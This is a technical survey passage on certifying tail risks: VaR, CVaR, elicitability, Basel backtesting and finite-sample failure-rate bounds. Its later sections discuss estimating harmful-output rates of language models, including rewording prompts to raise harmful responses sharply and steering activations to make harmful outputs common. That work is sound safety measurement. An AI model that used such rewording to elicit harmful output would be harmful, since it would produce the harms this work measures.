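This behaviour in blends also determines whether later losses can be used to rank competing forecasts of a quantity. A scoring function S(r, y) assigns a penalty based on the forecast r and the later loss y. Forecasters with lower average penalties rank higher.

The score used to check a forecast has to suit the quantity being forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician forecast the true mean for each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. The optimist did best when the score was the error divided by the forecast. The statistician did best under squared error, which is the appropriate score for a mean.

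A quantity is elicitable if there is a score whose expected value is lowest only at the quantity's true value, for every distribution under consideration. The exceedance probability at a fixed threshold is elicitable because it is the mean of a variable that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so squared error is such a score.

If an elicitable quantity has the same value t for two distributions, it also has the value t for any mixture of them. This is because the expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under the two distributions. Since t minimises both expected scores, it also minimises their average.

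CVaR fails this test. If a suitable score existed, 10 would minimise its expected value in the steady setting and in the erratic setting, and hence in the blend. But the blend's CVaR is 12.5, so no such score exists. Gneiting proves this with a similar pair of distributions that works at any level α.

bPOE is not elicitable alone either. At a threshold of 5, a system that loses 6 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 4 has a bPOE of 0.5. So does a system that loses 20 with probability 0.125 and otherwise nothing, but their even blend has a bPOE of 0.7.

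VaR passes the test, since the VaR of a blend lies between the VaRs of its parts. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, so we also need a score that works. The usual one is

S(r, y) = α(y − r) if y > r, and (1 − α)(r − y) otherwise.

At α = 0.99, the penalty for a forecast that is too low is 99 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. Raising the forecast r by a small amount h adds (1 − α)h to the penalty if the loss is at most r, and subtracts αh if the loss is greater than r. The expected change is h(F(r) − α), which is negative while F(r) is below α and positive once F(r) is above it, so the expected penalty is smallest at the α-quantile. If F is flat at exactly α, every point on the flat stretch gives the same minimum, so the penalty identifies VaR uniquely only when the quantile is unique.

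### Scoring VaR and CVaR together

The expected quantile score is lowest when the forecast is VaR, and its value there is β times the difference between CVaR and the mean loss. This suggests scoring VaR and CVaR together, and Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove that the pair is elicitable under mild conditions.

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of scores for investment returns. Translated into losses, with q as the forecast of VaR and c as the forecast of CVaR, one choice has the main term

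e^(−c) · ( q + (y − q)⁺/β − c − 1 ).

They add a quantile score for q, which does not move the minimum. For the main term, let M(q) be the expected value of q + (X − q)⁺/β, which Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise to obtain CVaR. The factor e^(−c) is positive, so for any c the best q is VaR, where M equals CVaR. The expected score changes with c at the rate e^(−c)(c − M), which is negative when c is below M and positive when c is above it, so the best c is CVaR.

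The steady and erratic settings are no longer a counterexample. Both have a CVaR of 10, but their VaRs are 10 and 0, so their (VaR, CVaR) pairs differ and the mixture does not have to preserve either pair.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that joint scoring can compare forecasters only if they report both VaR and CVaR. Emmer and colleagues describe a two-step alternative for continuous distributions. The tester first scores the quantile forecast, then holds that quantile fixed and uses squared error to score the forecast of the average loss beyond it. This procedure does not necessarily select the best overall forecasting method.

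### Counting exceedances and measuring losses

Backtesting means comparing a forecast or claim with later losses. If the claim is that losses exceed U with probability at most 0.01, a monitor can count the losses above U in the next 1,000 uses and compare the count with 10. If the uses are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution.

The timing of exceedances matters too. Emmer and colleagues cite a result by Christoffersen that a series of VaR forecasts is valid only if exceedances occur independently and with the right frequency. Ten exceedances in 1,000 uses are consistent with a 1% rate, but if all ten occur in the same afternoon, they suggest that the forecast did not adjust to a change in conditions.

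Checking a claimed CVaR requires data on the sizes of the losses, and the largest losses may be too rare to appear in that data. Suppose system A has an additional fault that causes a loss of one million with probability one in 100,000 per use. Its CVaR at 0.99 rises from 5 to 1,005, but 99% of monitoring periods of 1,000 uses contain no such loss. The exceedance probability at a threshold of 1 rises only from 0.005 to 0.00501, so a claim about the failure rate remains almost as accurate as before.

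### The Basel rules

Bank regulation uses CVaR to set capital and VaR to check the models. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own model bases its market-risk capital on CVaR (expected shortfall) at the 0.975 level. The bank starts from losses over ten days, uses a longer horizon for assets that take longer to sell, and calibrates the result to a period of market stress.

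In the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its one-day VaR at 0.99 with its daily results over the past year (250 trading days) and counts an exception whenever the loss exceeds VaR. It counts once with actual results and once with the results it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions, and the larger count decides the zone.

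| Zone | Exceptions | Capital multiplier | Probability for an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. Each trading desk is tested separately and loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 0.99 level or more than 30 at the 0.975 level in a year. These limits are nearly five times the 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions that an accurate model would have on average.

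The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates behind the zones. If losses exceed a model's VaR on 2% of days, twice the stated rate, the model still has a 43.9% chance of landing in the green zone. At 3% of days, the chance is 12.8%. The Committee chose three zones because any single cut-off would leave a substantial chance of either failing an accurate model or passing an inaccurate one.

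A green result only shows that there is no strong evidence against the model, so it is much weaker than a certificate that the exceedance rate is at most 1%, which requires strong evidence in the model's favour. A model with a true rate of 4% would have four or fewer exceptions in 250 days with probability 2.7%. Four exceptions therefore certify, at δ = 0.05, that the rate is below 4%, but not that it is below 3%.

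The Committee uses one-day figures because banks change their positions over longer periods, so a comparison with actual ten-day results would probably not be meaningful. The backtest counts the days on which losses exceed VaR. Like VaR itself, this count does not depend on how large those losses are, so a bank can pass with too little capital. A calm year also provides little evidence about a figure calibrated to a crisis.

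The Basel Committee requires banks to calculate VaR for default losses at the 0.999 level over one year. If the model is accurate, losses would exceed that VaR on average once in a thousand years, and the Committee acknowledges that standard backtesting cannot directly validate the model. Banks have to rely more on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenarios.

### Backtests for expected shortfall

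Gneiting's result led some researchers to doubt that expected shortfall could be backtested. According to Emmer and colleagues, Acerbi and Székely replied that elicitability matters for comparing forecasting methods but not for checking a single one. Fissler and colleagues accept this distinction. Checking one model requires only a statistic whose distribution is known when the model is correct, and Acerbi and Székely obtain that distribution by simulation.

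Emmer and colleagues propose a simpler check that replaces expected shortfall with the average of four quantiles. For α = 0.99, the levels are 0.99, 0.9925, 0.995 and 0.9975. A tester counts exceedances at each level and inspects the largest losses by hand. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) develops this idea into a joint test of several quantiles.

The four-quantile average never exceeds the true CVaR, because it uses the lowest quantile in each quarter of the tail. For system A, the quantiles are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the average is 2.5, half the true CVaR. For the system that loses five million with probability one in 100 million, all four quantiles are 0, although its CVaR is also 5. The manual inspection would not help unless the loss had already occurred. Using more levels improves the approximation, but each one reduces the power of the joint test for a given sample size. Emmer and colleagues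 conclude that validating expected shortfall requires a much longer sample than validating VaR with the same certainty.

Another approach is to check the whole forecast distribution. The tester evaluates each forecast distribution function at the loss later observed. If the forecasts are correct and continuous, the resulting values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Some reinsurers already do this. This approach avoids the problem of elicitability, but it has just as few extreme losses to work with.

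Fissler and colleagues recommend using the joint score to compare a bank's model with a standard model. They divide the difference between the average scores by an estimate of its standard deviation, then test whether either model is significantly better. A regulator can accept the bank's model unless it is significantly worse, or demand evidence that it is better. Fissler and colleagues compare the stricter rule to clinical trials in which a new drug must outperform an existing one.

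In their simulation, each day's return follows a normal distribution whose mean changes from day to day. An informed model uses the current mean, while an uninformed one uses the return distribution averaged over all possible days. When the bank used the informed model, the traditional and comparative tests gave it a green result in 87% to 94% of 10,000 simulated samples of 250 days. When the bank used the uninformed model, the traditional tests often accepted it even though the better standard model was available. The uninformed model has the correct exceedance rate over all days together, so counting exceptions doesn't reveal its flaw. The comparative test can detect that it understates the risk on bad days and overstates it on good ones.

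Different scores within the family can rank imperfect models differently, however. A regulator should therefore choose the score before seeing the results.

### When some losses are never observed

All these checks assume that the monitor learns the loss from every use. In practice, a lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hospital may lose track of patients who go elsewhere for treatment.

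A cautious monitor can count every missing outcome as a failure. Under a similar Basel Committee rule, a day with no available result or VaR figure generally counts as an exception. If one use in a thousand has no record, counting the missing outcomes as failures adds at most 0.001 to the failure rate. For CVaR, the monitor must assume that each missing loss equals the loss ceiling, so the same gap can raise the CVaR figure by far more.

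*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that larger samples do not solve the problem. Suppose a predictor must answer yes or no and loses 1 for each mistake. The monitor observes the correct answer in 25% of cases, and half of those answers are yes. A predictor that always answers no and one that always answers yes are then each wrong in half the observed cases. If every hidden answer is no, the CVaR at 0.5 is 0.25 for the predictor that always answers no and 1 for the other. If every hidden answer is yes, these figures are reversed. The monitor's records are the same in both situations, so they cannot be used to determine which predictor is safer.

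A certificate therefore needs an assumption about the hidden cases. Mansouri assumes that the odds of a yes differ by a factor of at most Γ between hidden and observed cases with the same recorded characteristics. The tester has to justify Γ from outside knowledge. In the example, Γ = 2 means the probability of a yes among the hidden cases is between 1/3 and 2/3. The error rate of either predictor is then between 0.375 and 0.625, and its CVaR at 0.5 is between 0.75 and 1. These bounds are enough to reject both predictors under a CVaR limit of 0.7, but not to rank them.

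For yes-or-no outcomes and bounded losses, Mansouri derives the exact range of CVaRs compatible with the observed data and Γ. The certificate widens this range to allow for sampling error and errors in the estimated probabilities. It covers all candidate predictors simultaneously, so a developer can choose among them after seeing the results. More data of the same kind can reduce the estimation error, but narrowing the exact range requires new information about the hidden cases or a stronger assumption.

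The tester can narrow the range by recovering some of the hidden outcomes. For a fixed loss threshold, Mansouri ranks the missing cases by how much each could reduce the range per unit of cost. A case ranks high if its outcome is very uncertain and the two possible outcomes would cause very different losses above the threshold. If both would cause the same excess loss, recovering the outcome doesn't narrow the range, however uncertain the outcome is. In experiments that concealed known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed threshold, compared with 16% with random selection.

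## Certifying failure rates and quantiles from finite samples

A tester who knows the outcome of every run can certify a failure rate from the number of failures and a quantile from the ranked losses. Both certificates come from the binomial distribution and hold for any loss distribution, even if losses have no upper bound.

### Counting failures

Suppose a system fails in k of n independent runs. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of k or fewer failures is

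B(k; n, p) = Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to k.

The probability of seeing no more failures than were observed falls as the failure rate p rises. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound U is the value of p at which this probability equals δ, so for any failure rate above U, the probability is below δ. Langford uses this calculation to get a bound of 0.47 for a classifier with 38 errors in 100 examples.

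The proof that the bound is valid starts from the fact that U is below the true rate p only if B(k; n, p) is less than δ. Let k* be the largest count k for which this holds. The certificate is false only if the test produces k* or fewer failures, which happens with probability B(k*; n, p), and this is less than δ.

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) gives an equivalent formula that most statistical software can evaluate, in which U is the (1 − δ)-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The error probability is usually lower than δ, rather than exactly δ as Basu describes it, because failures come in whole numbers. For example, with 59 runs, δ = 0.05 and a true rate of 6%, the bound is false only if no run fails, which has probability 0.94⁵⁹, or 2.6%.

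If no run fails, the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If n independent runs produce no failures, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate at δ = 0.05 is about 3/n, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. Certifying a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and certifying 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. Certifying 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 runs if one fails and about 6,290 if two fail.

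A system that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail such a test. To have a 95% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, its true failure rate must be about 1 in 58,000, which is 58 times lower than the rate the test certifies. A longer test that tolerates a few failures passes good systems more often.

Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed failure rate. It is valid for any loss between 0 and 1, but the bound is loose when failures are rare. After 2,995 runs without a failure, the bound is 2.2%, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 1.5 million such runs. Basu says the Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter by about a factor of two for small failure rates. With no failures, that factor is correct at about 24 runs, but it grows with the square root of n.

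Basu also compares candidate systems without dividing δ among them. The application is an assistant that reuses a stored answer when a classifier is confident that it recognises the request. A stricter confidence threshold means fewer wrong answers but also fewer reused ones. The tester fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, starting with the strictest, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first that fails. A false certificate is possible only if the first bad threshold in this order passes, which has probability at most δ. On a set of 1,102 requests with a 10% limit on wrong reuse, this procedure allowed the assistant to reuse answers for 94.0% of requests, compared with 73.8% for Hoeffding's bound with δ divided among the thresholds.

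### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing flight-control software would need. Suppose the software is allowed a failure probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. One copy on test would take 1.14 million years, on average, to fail once, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years. Certifying the limit with 95% confidence requires about three times as much testing, or about 340 years for 10,000 copies, with no failures.

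The testing time depends on the number of inputs rather than the elapsed operating time. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same one expected failure. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and the tester cannot reduce that rate. Checking whether each answer is correct can also take longer than producing it.

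Engineers have tried two ways to avoid the long test, and Butler and Finelli reject both. The first is to extrapolate from debugging. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs were removed. But the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

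The other approach is to run several independently written versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would then have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. This error is plausible, because Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

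According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What prior evidence can add

A certificate depends only on the test results. An assessor may also know that the developers are experienced, or that similar software has worked well elsewhere. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results by starting from a prior distribution over possible failure rates.

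Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, first consider an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, who treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this assessor's probability that the system survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance that the system survives for as long again as it has already been observed is therefore 50%. The assessor would need to have seen a billion hours of operation without failure to give it a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

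A more confident prior gives a more favorable result, but mostly because the assessor was already confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an assessor must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must put that chance at 45.8% before the test, and in another at 49.9%.

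A developer's record is too short to justify such beliefs. If all n of a team's earlier products met the requirement, and the assessor started with no view of the team's success rate, the next product will meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining this evidence with testing helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

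An assessor may only be able to defend part of a prior, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000". Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability of future success that is consistent with such a statement and the test results. For this statement, the lowest probability of no failures in the next 1,000 runs is 81.4% before testing and 88.1% after 1,000 runs without a failure.

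The prior distribution behind the second figure places the doubtful 10% at a failure probability of about 8 in 10,000, because a much worse system would probably have failed during the test and a much better one would be less likely to fail afterwards. However long the test continues, the lowest probability cannot rise above 90.5%, because the assessor's statement allows the failure probability to be exactly 1 in 10,000. To raise that limit, the assessor must also defend a belief that the failure probability is lower.

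The answer also depends on the quality of the records and on the independence of the runs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives an example with two failures in which, if the assessor does not know which failure modes occurred, a conservative analysis must use the lowest confidence among the possibilities. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results in which even a slight correlation between successive runs changed the conclusions significantly.

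Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the surrounding system so that it does not depend on ultra-reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance that bars claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. Certifying that rate takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, which is often feasible.

### Bounding a quantile by ranking the losses

To certify VaR, the tester sorts the n losses and reports one of the largest. Write q for the true VaR at level α. The largest loss in the sample is too low only if every loss is below q. Each loss is below q with probability at most α, since F is less than α at every level below q. The runs are independent, so the probability that all of them are below q is at most αⁿ. The largest loss is therefore a valid certificate if

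αⁿ ≤ δ.

At α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the smallest such n is 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485 and 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.0510. This is why the nuclear analysis uses 59 runs. The 0.99 quantile needs 299 runs at the same δ.

With more runs, the tester can report a lower-ranked loss. The r-th highest loss is too low only if fewer than r losses are at or above q. Each loss reaches q with probability at least β, so the chance that fewer than r do is at most B(r − 1; n, β). The r-th highest loss is valid if this bound is at most δ. With 181 runs at 95/95, the tester can report the fifth-highest loss.

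This method is equivalent to counting failures. For a fixed threshold x, the r-th highest loss is at most x exactly when r − 1 or fewer runs exceeded x. With r − 1 failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound is at most β exactly when B(r − 1; n, β) is at most δ, which is the condition for using the r-th highest loss. Checking that the largest of 299 losses is at most x is therefore the same test as checking that none of the 299 runs exceeded x, and it certifies the same claim.

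A valid certificate can still be too loose to be useful. System B loses 10,000 with probability 0.005, so its VaR at 0.99 is 0. But 299 runs include at least one failure with probability 78%, in which case the tester reports 10,000. With 3,000 runs, the tester can report the 21st-highest loss, which is 0 with probability about 92%.

Jang and Candès (2024), in *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression*, note that distribution-free methods can certify quantiles, but not means unless something limits the losses. A tester may want a bound for one exact condition, such as a road temperature of 0 °C, instead of an average over all conditions. They point out that when conditions vary continuously, no distribution-free interval for the median loss at an exact condition can shrink to zero width as the sample grows, because almost no runs take place at exactly that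 condition. They propose certifying a quantile for conditions near the chosen one instead. In one of their methods, the tester keeps each run with a probability that depends on how close its condition is to the chosen one, then treats the remaining runs as an ordinary sample. For the 0.99 quantile at δ = 0.05, at least 299 runs must remain.

### A band for all quantiles at once

The ranking method certifies a quantile at a level chosen in advance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers all levels together. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of the n losses that are at or below x. For δ up to 0.5, with probability at least 1 − δ,

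F(x) ≥ Fₙ(x) − ε at every x, where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Snell and colleagues derive bounds on the whole exceedance curve from a function G, and the right-hand side can serve as G. The certified VaR at level α is the smallest loss at which Fₙ is at least α + ε. Without a loss ceiling, such a loss exists only if ε is at most β, which requires far more runs than ranking does.

| Tail mass β, at δ = 0.05 | Runs needed by ranking | Runs needed by DKW |
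|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

The number of runs grows as 1/β for ranking and as 1/β² for DKW. DKW's correction ε is the same as Hoeffding's, so DKW holds at every threshold at once with no more runs than Hoeffding's bound needs for a single threshold. Both bounds are loose in the tail because they allow for the same error at every loss level. At a loss level that 1% of losses exceed, Fₙ varies only a fifth as much from sample to sample as it does at the median.

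### Quantile margins for a planned trajectory

*Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* applies the DKW inequality to an operating plan for a crystalliser, a vessel in which crystals grow from a solution. The growth rates are uncertain. The plan must keep both the average crystal size and the spread of sizes below a limit at each of 301 times, which gives 602 quantities to check. The method computes a VaR bound for each, with β = 0.10, and divides a total error probability of 0.05 among them.

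The two-sided version of the inequality requires 505 samples for this. The case study used only 200, which makes ε 0.159, larger than β. The paper therefore presents its curves as indicators of risk, not formal certificates.

Ranking would have worked with the data available. For an error probability of 0.05/602, the largest value is a valid bound with at least 90 samples, and the sixth-highest is valid with 200. The values come from an approximation of the crystalliser model, which cuts the computing time from about seven seconds to less than a millisecond. The tester must therefore still add a proven limit on the approximation error.

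The 602 bounds also don't show how often the plan violates at least one limit at some time. Adding the individual probabilities gives a figure far above 1, which is too large to be a useful bound. A simpler and more direct method is to treat the worst margin over all 602 quantities in each simulated run as that run's loss, and report the largest loss from 29 runs. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of future runs then stay within this margin throughout. This requirement is stricter than meeting each limit separately, so a plan that does the latter could still fail it.

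### Certificates for language models

A language model generates text at random, so the same prompt can sometimes produce a harmless response and sometimes a harmful one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper–Pearson method to bound the probability of a harmful response to a fixed prompt. They tested small models with prompts about explosives, hacking and bank robbery. In most experiments, they counted a response as harmful if it contained a word from a short list.

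Tests of 1,000 tokens each produced no harmful responses, and the upper bounds ranged from 0.038 to 0.284. The bounds are high because 1,000 tokens make only about 11 to 95 responses, judging by the formula. They are also slightly higher than a safety certificate requires, because a two-sided interval reserves half of δ for the lower end.

Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a lower bound, with no sampling error, on the probability of a harmful response. Their algorithm searches the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total cannot exceed the true probability, even if the search is incomplete. In one test the lower bound was about 6 in 10 million and the upper bound was 0.049. That lower bound would refute a claim that the probability is below one in a billion, although a lower bound cannot show that a model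 is safe.

A certificate for one prompt does not extend to others. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a question without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability of responding harmfully to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but rewording the question raised it to 19%. To certify the failure rate in use, the tester should therefore draw a new prompt from real use for every run, because 10,000 responses to 100 prompts are not 10,000 independent runs.

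*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the average risk score of a model's responses, where a guardrail (a classifier that checks text for harmful content) scores each response from 0 to 1. It uses the lower of two bounds, one of which equals 1 − δ^(1/n) when every score is 0. The system also runs the guardrail on each completed claim during generation, and goes back and tries again if the guardrail flags the claim.

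Using the same guardrail to filter responses and to measure their risk weakens the certificate. Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the system's responses follow the original model's distribution restricted to those that the guardrail accepts. If the guardrail only accepts or rejects, every response then has a measured risk of 0, including harmful responses that the guardrail misses. To account for those, the certificate would need risk scores from a separate judge.

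### Estimates of rarer failures

Angell and colleagues show why rare failures of language models matter. They tested models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

To avoid sampling so many responses, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. If the original model generates a response with probability p(y) and the unsafe version with probability q(y), each harmful response counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1. The average is then correct, because

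Σ q(y) · p(y)/q(y) = Σ p(y), summed over the harmful responses.

Suppose harmful responses have probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.5 in the unsafe one, and all have the same weight, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 samples from the unsafe model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. Drawing 500 samples directly from the original model would probably produce no harmful responses. In the experiments, importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

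These results are estimates, not upper bounds, and they can be far too low if the unsafe version rarely or never produces some kind of harmful response that the original model produces. Suppose the original model produces one kind with probability one in a million and another with probability one in 10,000, but the unsafe version produces the second kind with probability only one in 100,000. With 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance of missing the second kind, and the estimate is then about a hundred times too low. The estimate is still correct on average, because the rare sets of 500 samples that include the second kind give a huge overestimate.

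Even with direct samples added to the mix, the guaranteed bound remains about 3 divided by the number of direct samples, because the unsafe version might never produce some harmful responses and only direct samples provide evidence about those. To certify a lower rate, the tester needs an assumption, for example that the unsafe version produces every harmful response with at least 100 times the probability that the original model does. Dividing a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the unsafe version's failure rate by 100 would then give a valid bound for the original model. Samples cannot verify this assumption for responses that have not appeared.

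Angell and colleagues extrapolated from a sample of prompts to estimate the chance that at least one of n future prompts has a harmful-response probability above some threshold τ. If a share s of prompts has a probability at or below τ, this chance is 1 − sⁿ. They estimated s from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But both parts contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of request. Also, for any τ above the highest probability in the 30% sample, the estimate of s is 1 and the predicted risk is 0.

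Testers can use extreme-value theory to extrapolate beyond the largest observed loss. For many distributions, the losses above a high level approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has parameters for scale and heaviness of the tail. The tester fits these parameters to the largest losses in the sample and extends the fitted curve to larger losses. Angell and colleagues describe earlier work by Jones and colleagues (2025) that forecasts the worst-case risk of language models in this way, using the probability of one fixed harmful response to stand in for the probability of any harmful response. Nazeri and colleagues object that such forecasts have no guarantee of accuracy.

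The method has no guarantee because it assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. Suppose a system's losses are exponential with mean 1, except for the rare fault from the monitoring example, which causes a loss of one million with probability one in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss the fault. The largest loss in those runs will probably be below 12, and a curve that correctly identifies the exponential tail will put the probability of a loss above 1,000 at practically zero. The zero-failure bound from the same runs is 0.003, which is 300 times the true probability but is a valid upper bound.

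## Certifying tail averages from finite samples

A distribution-free certificate for CVaR or bPOE, unlike one for a failure rate or a quantile, needs an upper bound b on the loss, because the sample may miss rare losses of any size.

### Why a certificate needs a loss ceiling

Suppose all n test losses are 0, and let U₀ be the CVaR bound that the tester's method gives for such a sample. The true system might lose b with probability p and otherwise nothing. For p up to β, its CVaR is bp/β. It produces n zeros with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is greater than δ whenever p is less than

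q = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If U₀ were below bp/β for such a p, the certificate would be false with probability greater than δ. So U₀ must be at least bp/β for every p below q, which means that

U₀ ≥ bq/β.

If q is β or more, U₀ must be b.

The number q is also the Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.0003. Even after 10,000 harmless runs, any valid distribution-free bound on CVaR is therefore at least 0.006b at β = 0.05 and 0.030b at β = 0.01.

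If losses have no upper limit, b can be any number, so no finite U₀ is valid. Samples that contain some losses have the same problem. Any system can be given a fault so rare that n runs will almost certainly miss it, yet so costly that CVaR exceeds any chosen number c. The method then gives a bound of c or less almost as often for the faulty system as for the original. Every such bound is false for the faulty system, so a valid method can give one with probability at most δ. Since c can be any number, a valid method gives a finite bound for the original system with probability at most δ, however safe that system is and however long the test.

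Bahadur and Savage proved the corresponding result for the mean, which is CVaR with β = 1, in 1956. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, state its consequence for testing a one-sided claim about a mean. If a test rejects a true claim with probability at most δ for every distribution with a finite mean, it also rejects a false claim with probability at most δ.

Zhu and Duchi point out that a known limit on one side of the distribution removes this obstacle. Certifying that a system is safe requires an upper limit on losses. A tester who knows only that losses are never negative can use a sample to show that CVaR is high enough to reject a system, but not that it is low enough to certify one.

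The same argument applies to bPOE. At a threshold x, a system that loses b with probability p and nothing otherwise has a bPOE of bp/x, so after n observed losses of zero, a valid bound must be at least the smaller of bq/x and 1. If losses have no ceiling, the bound must be 1, which holds for every system.

### Two bounds on CVaR

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, starts from the average of the worst share β of the sample and adds a margin for sampling error. For losses between 0 and b, the bound is

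estimated CVaR + b · √(5 ln(3/δ)/(βn)).

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, use the DKW band to allow for a probability of ε at the ceiling that the sample does not show. Moving that much of the sample's probability to the ceiling gives Pariente and Indelman's formula, with the sample in place of the simulator:

(ε/β)b + (1 − ε/β) · (the average of the worst share β − ε of the sample).

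If ε is β or more, the bound is simply b.

For 10,000 losses near 0 and δ = 0.05, both bounds are far above the floor:

| Tail mass β | Floor | Brown | Thomas and Learned-Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.006b | 0.20b | 0.245b |
| 0.01 | 0.030b | 0.45b | b |

The DKW band allows for a hidden probability of 0.0122, about 41 times q. At β = 0.01 that exceeds the probability of the whole tail, so the second bound gives no information.

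Brown's margin grows as 1/√β and Thomas and Learned-Miller's as 1/β, so Brown's bound has the advantage when β is small. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is better when the sampled tail losses are already close to the ceiling b, because moving probability to the ceiling then adds little. Brown's margin does not depend on the sampled losses, and the resulting bound can exceed b. Thomas and Learned-Miller found their bound significantly tighter in most of their experiments.

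Brown's result also requires a continuous loss distribution, which systems A and B do not have. A tester can meet this requirement by adding a tiny positive random amount to every loss, which cannot lower CVaR.

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects the 2019 paper's statement that its upper bound did not depend on the ceiling. The bound does depend on the ceiling, but it does not need a lower limit on the losses. The argument from n zeros shows that any valid upper bound must depend on the ceiling.

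### Reducing the problem to an ordinary mean

The minimisation formula offers a way to get much closer to the floor. For any reserve γ,

CVaR_α(X) ≤ γ + E[(X − γ)⁺]/β.

If the tester fixes γ before the test, the only unknown on the right is the mean of (X − γ)⁺, the excess, whose values lie between 0 and b − γ. Any upper bound on the mean of a bounded variable then gives a CVaR certificate with the same δ. For bPOE, the tester instead fixes a and bounds E[(a(X − x) + 1)⁺], the mean of a variable that lies between 0 and a(b − x) + 1.

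The tester must not choose γ or a from the same losses that the certificate uses. The tester can instead choose a value from a few pilot runs, or compute the bound for m values chosen in advance, each with δ/m, and report the lowest bound.

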